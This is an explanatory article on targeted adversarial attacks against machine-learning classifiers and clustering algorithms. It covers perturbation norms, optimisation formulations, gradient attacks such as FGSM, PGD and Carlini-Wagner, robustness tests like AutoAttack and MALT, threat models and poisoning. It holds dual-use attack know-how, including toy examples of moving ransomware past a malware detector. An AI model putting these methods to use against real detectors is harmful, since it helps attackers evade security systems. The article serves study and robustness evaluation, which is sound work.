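# Targeted adversarial attacks: from supervised classifiers to clustering and other unsupervised learners

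## Classifiers, clusterings and the idea of a targeted attack

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate change to its data that makes the system produce a wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance the wrong output a particular sample should receive, and the attack fails if the sample receives any other. Researchers developed this idea for supervised classifiers, which sort inputs into classes fixed beforehand. For example, an attacker might look for a small change to a photograph of a bus that makes the classifier label it "ostrich". Clustering algorithms and other unsupervised learners have no predefined classes to target. Most clustering algorithms also compute their groups anew for each dataset, including any altered points, so the attacker's changes can also alter the target group.

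### From input to class

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes one score, called a logit, for each class. It returns the class with the highest logit. A neural network computes the logits through many layers, often using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A toy classifier whose input is just two numbers has all the parts that matter here.

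Suppose a malware detector measures only how heavily a program encrypts files ($x_1$) and how heavily it records keystrokes ($x_2$). The detector has three classes, ransomware, spyware and harmless software, and their logits are $x_1$, $x_2$ and the constant 1. A program at (2, 1.5) gets the logits 2, 1.5 and 1, so the detector labels it ransomware. Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. Here the probabilities are about 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186.

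The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits a given label. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. For our program, the loss is 0.68 if the label is "ransomware" and 1.68 if it is "harmless". Training a supervised learner means adjusting its weights until the average loss over a set of correctly labelled examples is low. The gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each adjustable number, gives the direction in which to adjust them.

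An attacker can use the same tool but hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For the program at (2, 1.5) and the label "ransomware", that gradient is roughly (−0.49, 0.31), so the loss grows fastest if the program encrypts less and records more keystrokes.

A class's decision region is the set of all inputs that receive that class. In the toy example, the harmless region is the corner where both measurements are below 1. Outside that corner, the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$ separates ransomware from spyware. Our program is a straight-line distance of 0.35 from the spyware region and 1.12 from the harmless one.

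### Any wrong class, or one in particular

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the sample to any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns the sample to the target class, which the attacker chose. The smallest untargeted attack on our program moves it just across the diagonal, and the detector then labels it spyware. This counts as a success, but a criminal gang gains nothing from it, since the detector still blocks the program. The gang wants the program labelled harmless, which requires moving it about three times as far. The factor of three is specific to this toy example, but a particular wrong class can never be closer than the nearest wrong class. Another gang might want the detector to assign its program to a malware family that a rival gang writes, so that investigators go after the rival.

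*Learning to Look Benign* (2026), a paper on Windows malware detectors, distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks slightly differently. An untargeted attack must move the sample out of the malware class altogether, while a targeted one must pass it off as a chosen kind of benign software, such as an office application or a security tool. An attacker might benefit from choosing the kind because a system might trust some kinds of software more than others, although nobody has yet confirmed that the disguise would gain that trust in practice.

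*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, describes a targeted attack outside malware detection. It makes a humanoid robot's vision system, which recognises 28 kinds of object, classify a slightly altered picture of laundry detergent as a cup. The survey uses "error-specific" and "error-generic" for what most later authors call targeted and untargeted, because security researchers already used "targeted" for attacks on a chosen set of samples, whatever the error.

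With only two classes, the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears. A filter that misclassifies a spam message can only label it legitimate, so the only wrong class is also the target class. This matters when reading the early literature, most of which dealt with such filters.

### The size of a change

Attackers rarely have a free hand. A spam message must still sell something, and an altered photograph should still look like the original. The standard way to express this is to write the change as a perturbation δ, so that the classifier receives $x + δ$, and to cap the size of δ with a budget. Size depends on the norm, and the common norms can disagree a good deal about the same vector. Take δ = (3, 0, −4), a change to an image of three pixels:

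- The L0 norm counts the entries that differ from zero. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, $\sqrt{3^2 + 0^2 + 4^2} = 5$.
- The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest single change, ignoring sign. Here it is 4.

A budget of 4 therefore allows this perturbation under L∞ but not under L2. The same L∞ budget also allows (4, 4, 4), which changes every pixel and has an L2 length of almost 7. Some authors also use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which is 7 for the original δ.

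The choice of norm shapes what an attack looks like. Biggio and Roli describe how, on images, L2 and L∞ budgets tend to produce a faint blur over all the pixels, while an L1 budget tends to concentrate the change in a few pixels, which looks like salt-and-pepper noise. For a spam message, the natural measure is the number of words altered, which is an L0 count if each word is recorded only as present or absent. These measures are only stand-ins for what a person would notice, and are convenient because an algorithm can compute them.

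### Forming groups without labels

In unsupervised learning, the data come without correct answers, and the algorithm has to find structure in the inputs alone. Unsupervised learners include autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to compress an input and rebuild it, and clustering algorithms. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) describes clustering as grouping points by whether they are mathematically close enough to belong together. Most of the difficulty is in defining "close enough". Four common algorithms define it differently, and five points on a line, at 1, 2, 4, 9 and 11, are enough to show how.

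In **k-means**, the user chooses the number of clusters, k, and k starting centroids. The algorithm assigns every point to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose the points are 1, 2, 4, 9 and 11, with k = 2 and starting centroids at 1 and 2. The first round puts 1 in one cluster and the other four points in a second, with a mean of 6.5. The point at 2 joins the first cluster in the second round, and the point at 4 joins it in the third. The algorithm then stops with {1, 2, 4} and {9, 11}, whose centroids are 2.33 and 10. No round can increase the total squared distance between points and their centroids, so the procedure always ends, though a different start may lead to a better grouping.

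**Hierarchical clustering.** Usually, every point starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. The user then cuts the resulting tree at some height to get a grouping. The linkage is the rule for measuring the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between their two nearest members, which for {1, 2, 4} and {9, 11} is 5. Complete linkage uses the distance between the two members furthest apart, which is 10. Ward linkage uses the increase in total squared distance to the centroids if the two clusters merged, which is about 70.5. A well-known weakness of single linkage is that a thin row of points between two large groups is enough to join them, because only the nearest pair counts.

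**DBSCAN** groups points by density and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. The user sets a radius and a minimum count. A point is a core point if at least that many points, itself included, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other share a cluster, and other points within the radius of a core point join its cluster. The remaining points are noise and belong to no cluster. With a radius of 2 and a minimum of 3, only the point at 2 is a core point. The points at 1 and 4 join its cluster, and those at 9 and 11 are noise.

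**Spectral clustering.** The method first builds a graph that joins similar points by edges, with larger weights for closer pairs. Let $W$ be the matrix of these weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each point's total weight. The eigenvectors of $D - W$ (the vectors that this matrix only scales) with the smallest eigenvalues give the points new coordinates, and k-means then clusters the points in those coordinates. If we join only points at most 3 apart, the graph splits into two separate pieces, {1, 2, 4} and {9, 11}. All the points in a piece have the same new coordinates, so k-means can easily separate the two pieces. Spectral clustering is useful for shapes such as two nested rings, which k-means cannot separate in the original coordinates because the rings have the same centroid.

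A classifier is a function of one input. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) write a clustering algorithm as a function of the whole dataset, so moving one point can also move the border between clusters. After the k-means run above, the border lies halfway between the two centroids, at 6.17. If the point at 4 moves to 6, it is still on the lower cluster's side of that border. But running k-means again from the same starting centroids gives {1, 2} and {6, 9, 11}, with a new border at 5.08, so the point changes clusters without reaching the old border.

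### Two separate beginnings

Biggio and Roli trace adversarial machine learning back to work on spam in 2004. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. Each change to a message has a cost, and the spammer, who has complete information about the filter, looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that makes the filter accept the message. The spammer makes those changes only if the gain exceeds the cost. Lowd and Meek (2005) thought complete information was unrealistic, so in *Adversarial Learning* they studied an attacker who can only submit messages and see how the filter classifies them.

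These early attacks dealt mainly with simple filters, many of them linear, which add up a weight for every word. For some years there was hope that nonlinear classifiers would resist. As Biggio and Roli recount, Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. But they had in effect designed that strategy against linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov also co-authored *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013 and described an attack that followed the gradient of the classifier's own score.

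Their attack was evasion, which alters inputs to a detector that is already trained. It could only add keywords to a PDF file, since removing them tends to break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. The attack also worked on nonlinear detectors, although it had trouble at first with some neural networks because their scores were so flat that the gradient gave no direction. An extra term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files got around this. The paper also shows a handwritten 3 that a classifier mistakes for a 7.

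Neural-network researchers reached a similar idea from a different starting point. To understand what networks learn, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's classification. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the resulting images. Their search takes a target label as an input, and in their best-known demonstration, a set of quite different pictures are all classified as "ostrich" after changes that a viewer can hardly see.

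In their comparison on handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while far smaller adversarial changes left none. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the main cause of this vulnerability was the networks' largely linear behaviour.

The work on clustering has a different origin, in surveillance. Dutrisac's 2007 master's thesis, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, developed ways to defeat automated analysis of surveillance data, including cluster analysis. In *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008) then started from the observation that people with something to conceal have records that are only mildly unusual, because what they do is illicit but they try to look normal. Such records form small clusters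 on the fringes of normal clusters, where many standard algorithms miss them. A few carefully chosen extra records can mislead more sophisticated algorithms as well.

The idea attracted little follow-up for several years. When Biggio and colleagues proposed a general framework for attacks on clustering in 2013, they could cite only a few earlier works that touched on the problem, none of which offered a defence.

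## The targeted attack as an optimisation problem

Suppose an attacker has full access to a trained classifier and wants it to assign the sample $x$ to the target class $t$. The attacker needs a small perturbation $δ$ such that $f(x + δ) = t$, where $f$ gives the class that the classifier returns. Researchers have formulated this problem in three ways, and most attack algorithms approximately solve one of them.

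### Three forms of the problem

Written as a formula, the search by Szegedy and colleagues for the smallest change is:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The second condition keeps the altered input valid. Each of an image's $n$ pixel values must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Other kinds of data need other limits, so Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, allow any set of admissible inputs. They note that the shape of this set partly determines how hard the problem is.

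The first condition is awkward for gradient methods because the class changes in jumps. Almost everywhere, a tiny change to the pixels leaves the class as it was, so there is no slope to follow. The second form therefore replaces the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $\ell(x+\delta, t)$ is the loss for the target label, which falls smoothly as the classifier gets closer to predicting $t$. The positive constant $c$ sets how much this loss counts relative to the size of $\delta$. If $c$ is close to zero, the best solution is to change nothing, and if $c$ is very large, the size of $\delta$ hardly matters. The solution isn't guaranteed to be classified as $t$, so the attacker solves the problem for several values of $c$ and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

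In the third form, the attacker fixes a budget ε beforehand and gets the loss as low as the budget permits:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first form measures how far the sample is from class $t$, while the third tests whether an attacker with a given budget can get it there. For some losses, the smallest successful budget in the third form equals the distance in the first, but this is not always true for the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the target's probability. Suppose two perturbations fit the budget. One gives the target a probability of 45% and a single other class 55%. The other gives the target 40% and two other classes 30% each. The first perturbation has the lower loss, 0.80 against 0.92, but only the second makes the classifier output $t$.

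An untargeted attacker has no target label $t$, so it tries to raise the loss on the correct label $y$. Written as a minimisation, its loss term is $-\ell(x+\delta, y)$, where the targeted attacker has $+\ell(x+\delta, t)$. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, compares the untargeted version to undoing the classifier's training. The targeted version resembles training on a wrongly labelled example, except that it changes the input while keeping the weights fixed. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) covers both cases by requiring the output to lie in a set of acceptable classes. This set contains only $t$ for a targeted attack and every class except $y$ for an untargeted one.

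### A linear classifier, worked through

For a linear classifier, we can solve the first form by hand. Suppose the classifier has two input features and three classes, with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The sample $x$ = (3, 1) gets the logits 3, 1 and −4, so the classifier puts it in class 1.

For class $t$ to overtake class 1, the perturbation has to close the gap between their logits. A perturbation δ closes it by $(w_t - w_1)\cdot\delta$, where $w_t$ and $w_1$ are the two classes' weights. Under the L2 norm, the most efficient direction is along $w_t - w_1$ itself, and each unit of length closes the gap by the L2 length of that vector. So the distance to the boundary is

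$$\frac{z_1 - z_t}{\|w_t - w_1\|_2}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_t$ are the logits. For class 2 the gap is 2 and the weights differ by (−1, 1), which gives 2/√2 = 1.41. For class 3 the gap is 7 and the weights differ by (−2, −1), which gives 7/√5 = 3.13.

Under L∞, every input may move by the full budget at once, each in whichever direction helps. One unit of budget then closes the gap by the sum of the absolute weight differences. The distances are 2/2 = 1 for class 2 and 7/3 = 2.33 for class 3. (These perturbations produce an exact tie, and the attacker needs to go a hair further.)

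Untargeted and targeted attacks use the loss gradient with opposite signs. At (3, 1), the gradient of the loss for the correct label, class 1, is about (−0.12, 0.12). An untargeted attacker increases this loss by lowering the first input and raising the second, and with an L∞ budget of 2.5 reaches (0.5, 3.5), deep in class 2. The gradient of the loss for class 3 is about (1.88, 1.12). An attacker who wants class 3 decreases this loss by lowering both inputs, and with the same budget reaches (0.5, −1.5), which the classifier assigns to class 3.

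The formula compares only two classes, so it can underestimate the distance to the target class. At a different starting point, (3, 2.5), the logits are 3, 2.5 and −5.5. The formula gives a distance to class 3 of 8.5/√5 = 3.80, and the step ends at (−0.4, 0.8). Classes 1 and 3 tie there at −0.4, but the classifier picks class 2, whose logit is 0.8. The nearest point where class 3 is at least level with both others is (0, 0), at a distance of 3.91. In general, the target's logit must exceed those of all other classes, not just the original class, so the pairwise distance is a lower bound. It can be finite even when no solution exists. If a classifier with a single input $x$ has the logits $x$, $-x$ and −1, the third logit exceeds the first wherever $x$ is below −1, but no value of $x$ makes it exceed both.

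Limits on valid inputs can also make a target class unreachable. If both inputs had to be zero or more, as pixel values do, class 3's logit would never be above zero and the other two logits would never be below zero. An attacker could at best produce a three-way tie, at the origin.

### From L-BFGS to many small steps

Real networks have curved boundaries and no such formula, so attackers search numerically. Szegedy and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates from its last few gradients how the slope is changing, and that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. They applied it to the penalty form:

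1. Pick a value for the constant $c$.
2. Run the optimiser until the sum of the size term and the loss for $t$ stops falling.
3. Check whether the classifier now returns $t$.
4. Adjust $c$ and repeat, keeping the smallest perturbation that worked.

In their version, $c$ multiplies the size of δ rather than the loss, so a larger $c$ means a smaller perturbation, the reverse of the formula above. The method gives the exact answer for a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss has many dips, so the answer is approximate. It was still good enough in 2013 to produce the "ostrich" pictures, with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image.

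The drawback is cost, since every image needs a full optimisation for each value of $c$. Goodfellow and colleagues went to the other extreme with the fast gradient sign method, which computes one gradient and takes one step. Their version was untargeted. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the version with a target:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,t)\big)$$

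Every pixel moves by the whole budget ε in whichever direction lowers the loss for $t$. This is the third form with an L∞ budget, and it would be the best step if the loss were linear in the input. In the worked example above, it moves from (3, 1) straight towards class 3 and needs a budget of 2.33, the true minimum. In a deep network, long before the step ends, the gradient at $x$ is no longer a reliable indicator of which direction lowers the loss.

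The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and look again after each. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), the same three researchers describe the iterative least-likely-class method, which works on images with brightness levels from 0 to 255:

1. Find the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability on the original image, and make it the target.
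2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that class at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by one brightness level in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, or that has left the valid range.
5. Return to the second step, for 1.25ε rounds in total or ε + 4, whichever is fewer.

A budget of 16 therefore takes 20 rounds. They chose the least likely class as the target because many of the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet are similar, and an untargeted attack may only make the classifier confuse one breed of sled dog with another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack makes the classifier mistake a dog for an aeroplane, for example.

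With a budget of 16, the attack cut the accuracy of the image classifier Inception v3 from 78.3% to 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues base their claim that more than 99% of the images are misclassified on this result. However, that figure counts every error, including images assigned to a class other than the intended one.

Projected gradient descent, which became the usual name for this family of attacks, adds a random start. As Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, describes it, the attack begins at a random point near $x$ and after each step projects the result back onto the budget. For a target $t$, the update is

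$$x_{j+1} = P\big(x_j - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_j,t))\big)$$

where α is the step size and $P$ replaces a point that has gone too far with the nearest one that the budget allows. Under L∞, that is the same clipping as before. Under L2, it shrinks the whole perturbation: with a budget of 3.5, the perturbation (−3, −3) has a length of 4.24 and becomes (−2.47, −2.47). The random start helps because a gradient method ends in whatever dip lies downhill from where it began, and several starts give it several chances. Typical settings are modest. Lindqvist, following earlier work, uses seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 for small colour photographs.

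### The logit margin

These step-by-step attacks work within a fixed budget and make no effort to stay well inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the penalty form to find smaller perturbations, and asked which loss to put in it. They tried seven on handwritten digits. The best one uses the logits directly:

$$m(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

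When the confidence constant κ is 0, this margin is the amount by which the strongest rival class leads the target, and it is zero once the target leads. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that the optimiser then has only the distance left to reduce. The usual loss never reaches zero, so the optimiser keeps lowering it after the attack has succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner penalise the squared L2 length, so for the linear classifier we minimise $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,m(x+\delta)$, starting from (3, 1) and targeting class 2. With $c$ = 1, the best perturbation has length 0.71, which is halfway to the boundary, so the attack fails. With any $c$ of 2 or more, the length is 1.41, exactly the minimum needed to reach the boundary. With the usual loss in place of $m$, the perturbation ends on the boundary only when $c$ is about 4. Smaller values fall short,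 and $c$ = 8 overshoots, giving a length of 1.90.

Raising κ pushes the perturbed input further past the decision boundary. With κ = 1, the target's logit must exceed every other logit by at least 1, and the size of the perturbation grows from 1.41 to 2.12. The extra margin is useful when the attacker builds the perturbation on one model and wants it to work on another.

Using logits also avoids large changes in slope during the search. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line along the path from an image to its adversarial version, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. For one probability-based loss, the slope was about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly half a million times steeper. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is then far too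 large later on. With randomly chosen targets, three probability-based losses reached the target in only 44% to 55% of cases. The usual loss always reached it, but with about a quarter more distortion than the margin.

The full L2 attack runs as follows:

1. **Remove the limits on pixel values.** The attack writes each pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 whatever $w$ is, and searches over $w$. Clipping pixels after each step can confuse optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.
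2. **Minimise for a fixed $c$**, with up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.
3. **Search over $c$.** Twenty rounds of binary search look for the smallest value that reaches the target. The perturbation found this way was within 5% of the best available in 70% of cases.
4. **Round to whole brightness levels.** This can spoil a very small perturbation, in which case a further search changes one pixel value at a time until the attack works again.

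The other two norms, L∞ and L0, needed workarounds. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent oscillates, shrinking the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by a tenth each time the attack succeeds with all changes below it. The L0 norm has no useful gradient, so they run the L2 attack, freeze the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeat until the attack fails. An earlier L0 method grew the set of altered pixels by testing them in pairs, which took too much computation to run on ImageNet.

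Defensive distillation shows how much the choice of loss mattered. This defence trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and in its designers' tests it cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner traced the drop to a side effect of distillation, which made the network's logits about 80 times larger on average. The softmax probabilities were then so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded their gradients to zero. This stopped earlier attacks that relied on those gradients, but the margin attack reached its target every time.

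Carlini and Wagner also ran their own versions of the older attacks and counted how often each one produced the chosen class, whatever the size of the perturbation. The table gives their results for the L∞ attacks. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small photographs in ten classes. The results date from 2016, apply to undefended networks, and are of historical interest only.

| Attack | MNIST, random target | CIFAR-10, random target | ImageNet, random target | ImageNet, least likely class |
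|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 42% | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Many small steps | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The one-step attack very often causes some error but almost never the one the attacker chose. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63% to 69% for its untargeted version. Most of the improvement in targeted success came from taking many steps. Carlini and Wagner contributed more by making the perturbations smaller, especially under L2 and L0, where theirs were two to ten times smaller than the best earlier ones. Even under L∞, they could give an ImageNet picture any label they chose by flipping the lowest bit of its pixel values.

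### Choosing the target

A success rate for a targeted attack means little unless we know how the attacker picked the target. Carlini and Wagner report three versions:

- **Best case:** attack every wrong class and report the easiest.
- **Average case:** pick one wrong class at random.
- **Worst case:** attack every wrong class and report the hardest.

For the linear classifier at (3, 1), the best case under L2 is class 2, at a distance of 1.41, and the worst is class 3, at 3.13. The average over the two is 2.27. Attacking every class takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 on ImageNet. An attacker can instead target the least likely class as a guess at the worst case. This takes less computation because the attacker can read that class off the classifier's output and needs to attack only once, but the least likely class may not be the furthest away.

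If the search is perfect, the best case is the same as the smallest untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the closest, so they consider targeted attacks the stronger kind. Lindqvist notes that a later paper by Kurakin and colleagues found targeted attacks much weaker, even with the hardest targets, and reports the same from experiments with random targets. The two sides are largely measuring different things. An attack that must reach one class, chosen at random or for its difficulty, will naturally succeed less often than one that may end in any wrong class, but this doesn't apply to a set of targeted attacks on many classes in which any error counts.

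### Targeted attacks as a test of robustness

Evaluators usually want to know a classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test samples that it classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation within a budget. Any error counts against robust accuracy, so an untargeted attack would be sufficient if it tried every perturbation. No practical attack does, and if the search misses a perturbation that causes an error, the classifier looks more robust than it is.

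Aiming at specific classes can find errors that an untargeted search misses. Kurakin and colleagues ran an untargeted iterative attack and one aimed at the least likely class on the same undefended network, with the same steps and budgets. At a budget of 16, the network's accuracy was 25.9% under the untargeted attack and 0.7% under the targeted one. Raising the budget from 2 to 16 lowered accuracy under the untargeted attack only from 31.4% to 25.9%.

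AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, builds this into a standard test. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, describe its four parts and count their cost in passes, where one pass computes either the network's output or a gradient:

- An untargeted attack with APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, takes 200 passes per image.
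- APGD then attacks the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, one after another, for 1,800 passes. It uses a logit margin divided by the spread among the top logits, so that a network cannot hide its gradients by inflating its logits.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation, attacks the same nine classes for about 2,700 passes.
- Square, an untargeted attack that needs no gradients, takes 5,000 passes.

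Once one part succeeds on an image, the later parts skip it. The limit of nine targets saves computation, but on ImageNet it leaves 990 wrong classes untried by the targeted parts. The selection rule also has a weakness, which appears if the linear example gains a fourth class whose logit is half the first input plus 0.5. At (3, 1) this logit is 2, so class 4 is the runner-up, ahead of class 2 with a logit of 1. But the weights of class 4 differ from those of class 1 by only (−0.5, 0), so closing the gap of 1 between their logits takes a distance of 1/0.5 = 2. Class 2 is only 1.41 away, so an attacker who ranks targets by their logits would start with the farther class.

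Melamed and colleagues' method, MALT, ranks targets by this distance instead. For each of the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, it computes

$$\frac{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}{\|\nabla z_y(x) - \nabla z_i(x)\|_2}$$

where $y$ is the current class and $i$ the candidate. This is the distance formula for a linear classifier, with gradients in place of weights. MALT then runs APGD against the nine classes with the lowest scores. On one ImageNet picture that had survived AutoAttack, it succeeded with the class that ranked 52nd by logit.

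A deep network isn't linear, so the ranking may not hold for it. Melamed and colleagues argue that networks are nearly linear over the short distances between an image and its adversarial examples. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks with data confined to a low-dimensional subspace. That setting is far from the networks they attack, but they also support the claim with measurements on larger networks.

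MALT's practical advantage is mainly speed. It needs about 1,900 passes, compared with about 9,700 for AutoAttack, and ran about five times faster on ImageNet. On nine defended classifiers, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and lowered measured robust accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. This small difference suggests that AutoAttack's cruder choice of targets missed few errors that MALT could find. For these classifiers, well-chosen targeted attacks could therefore replace all four of AutoAttack's attacks. In 2024, Melamed and colleagues still described AutoAttack as the state of the art and RobustBench, the public ranking that relies on it, as the standard benchmark.

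Zhang and colleagues evaluate probabilistic robustness rather than searching for the worst perturbation. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution leaves the class unchanged. Their training method gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples. A classifier can do well on this measure and still be vulnerable to a targeted attack, because a very small region of the target class near the sample hardly affects the probability, but a gradient search may still find it.

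## What the attacker is assumed to want, know and control

Carlini and Wagner assume an attacker who wants the network to output one particular wrong class, can read all of its weights, and may change any pixel as long as the total change is small. These assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability make up a threat model. Changing any one of them can make an easy attack impossible, so a claim that a classifier is robust means little without a stated threat model.

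### Goal, knowledge and capability

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks on a network intrusion detector along three axes:

- **Influence:** whether the attacker alters the training data or only probes the trained detector.
- **Specificity:** whether the attack concerns a few particular points or any point of a broad kind.
- **Security violation:** whether intrusions pass as normal traffic (an integrity violation) or the detector makes so many errors that nobody can use it (an availability violation).

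Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, rather than making knowledge one of their axes. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy violations and distinguished between what the attacker knows about the algorithm, the features and the data. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which warns against relying on secrets that are unlikely to stay secret, but they note that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make the analysis too pessimistic.

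Biggio and Roli put all three assumptions into one optimisation problem:

$$\max_{D' \in \Phi(D)} A(D', \theta)$$

The attacker starts with the samples $D$ and looks for altered versions $D'$. Their goal determines $A$, a score for how well $D'$ meets that goal. Their capability determines $\Phi(D)$, the set of alterations they can make. Their knowledge, θ, covers the training data, the features, the algorithm and the trained weights. In a targeted attack with a budget, $A$ is minus the loss for the target class, $\Phi(D)$ is the set of alterations within the budget and the limits on pixel values, and θ is the network the attacker uses to compute the loss.

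The toy malware detector, with logits $x_1$ (encryption), $x_2$ (keystroke recording) and 1 (harmless), shows how each assumption affects an attack on the ransomware program at (2, 1.5). As before, a move of 0.35 is enough if the goal is any wrong class, while the harmless class requires 1.12. If the attacker can only add behaviour, because removing any would break the program, the spyware class can still be reached with a move of 0.5, but the harmless class cannot, since both measurements would have to fall. If the attacker can make any change but wrongly believes that the harmless logit is 1.2, they would expect a move to (1.19, 1.18) to succeed, but the real detector still labels the program ransomware.

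*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), keeps the three security violations as the attacker's goals. It divides the attacker's knowledge into white-box, black-box and a range of gray-box cases in between, such as knowing a network's design but not its weights. It also lists six capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the test data, the model's parameters and the source code, and the fifth is query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels of poisoned training samples.

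White-box attacks are mainly useful as a worst case. Attackers without access to the weights have to rely on queries or a surrogate model, but Biggio and Roli point out that such attackers always know something about the target. They know what the classifier is for, and they need some idea of which features it uses. For example, adding code that never runs has no effect on a malware detector that only monitors what programs do.

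### Two meanings of "targeted"

Barreno and colleagues, whose detector had only two outputs, use "targeted" to describe which samples an attack concerns, not which wrong class those samples must receive. The NIST taxonomy uses the word in both senses. It calls an evasion attack targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong class, and a poisoning attack targeted if it concerns a few chosen samples.

An attack can have either property without the other:

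| | Any wrong class will do | Only a chosen class will do |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen samples** | Someone wears printed glasses so that a face recogniser fails to identify them | Someone wears printed glasses so that it identifies them as a particular colleague |
| **Any samples** | One fixed perturbation, added to almost any image, makes a classifier mislabel it | A classifier gives the attacker's class to any image that contains a small trigger pattern |

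Vassilev and colleagues describe the glasses and the fixed perturbation, which is known as a universal perturbation. Researchers have demonstrated the glasses for both purposes. The trigger pattern is a backdoor. Only impersonating the colleague is targeted in both senses.

### Evasion and poisoning

In evasion, the weights stay fixed and the attacker changes the sample. In poisoning, the attacker can leave the sample alone and change the weights, by way of the training data. For an unaltered sample $x$ and a target class $t$, the poisoning problem is

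$$\min_{P}\ \ell(x,\,t;\,w_P) \quad \text{where} \quad w_P = \arg\min_w\ L(D \cup P,\, w)$$

Here $D$ is the clean training data, $P$ the attacker's additions, $L$ the training loss and $w_P$ the resulting weights. This problem is much harder to solve than evasion, because testing a candidate $P$ exactly requires retraining the classifier.

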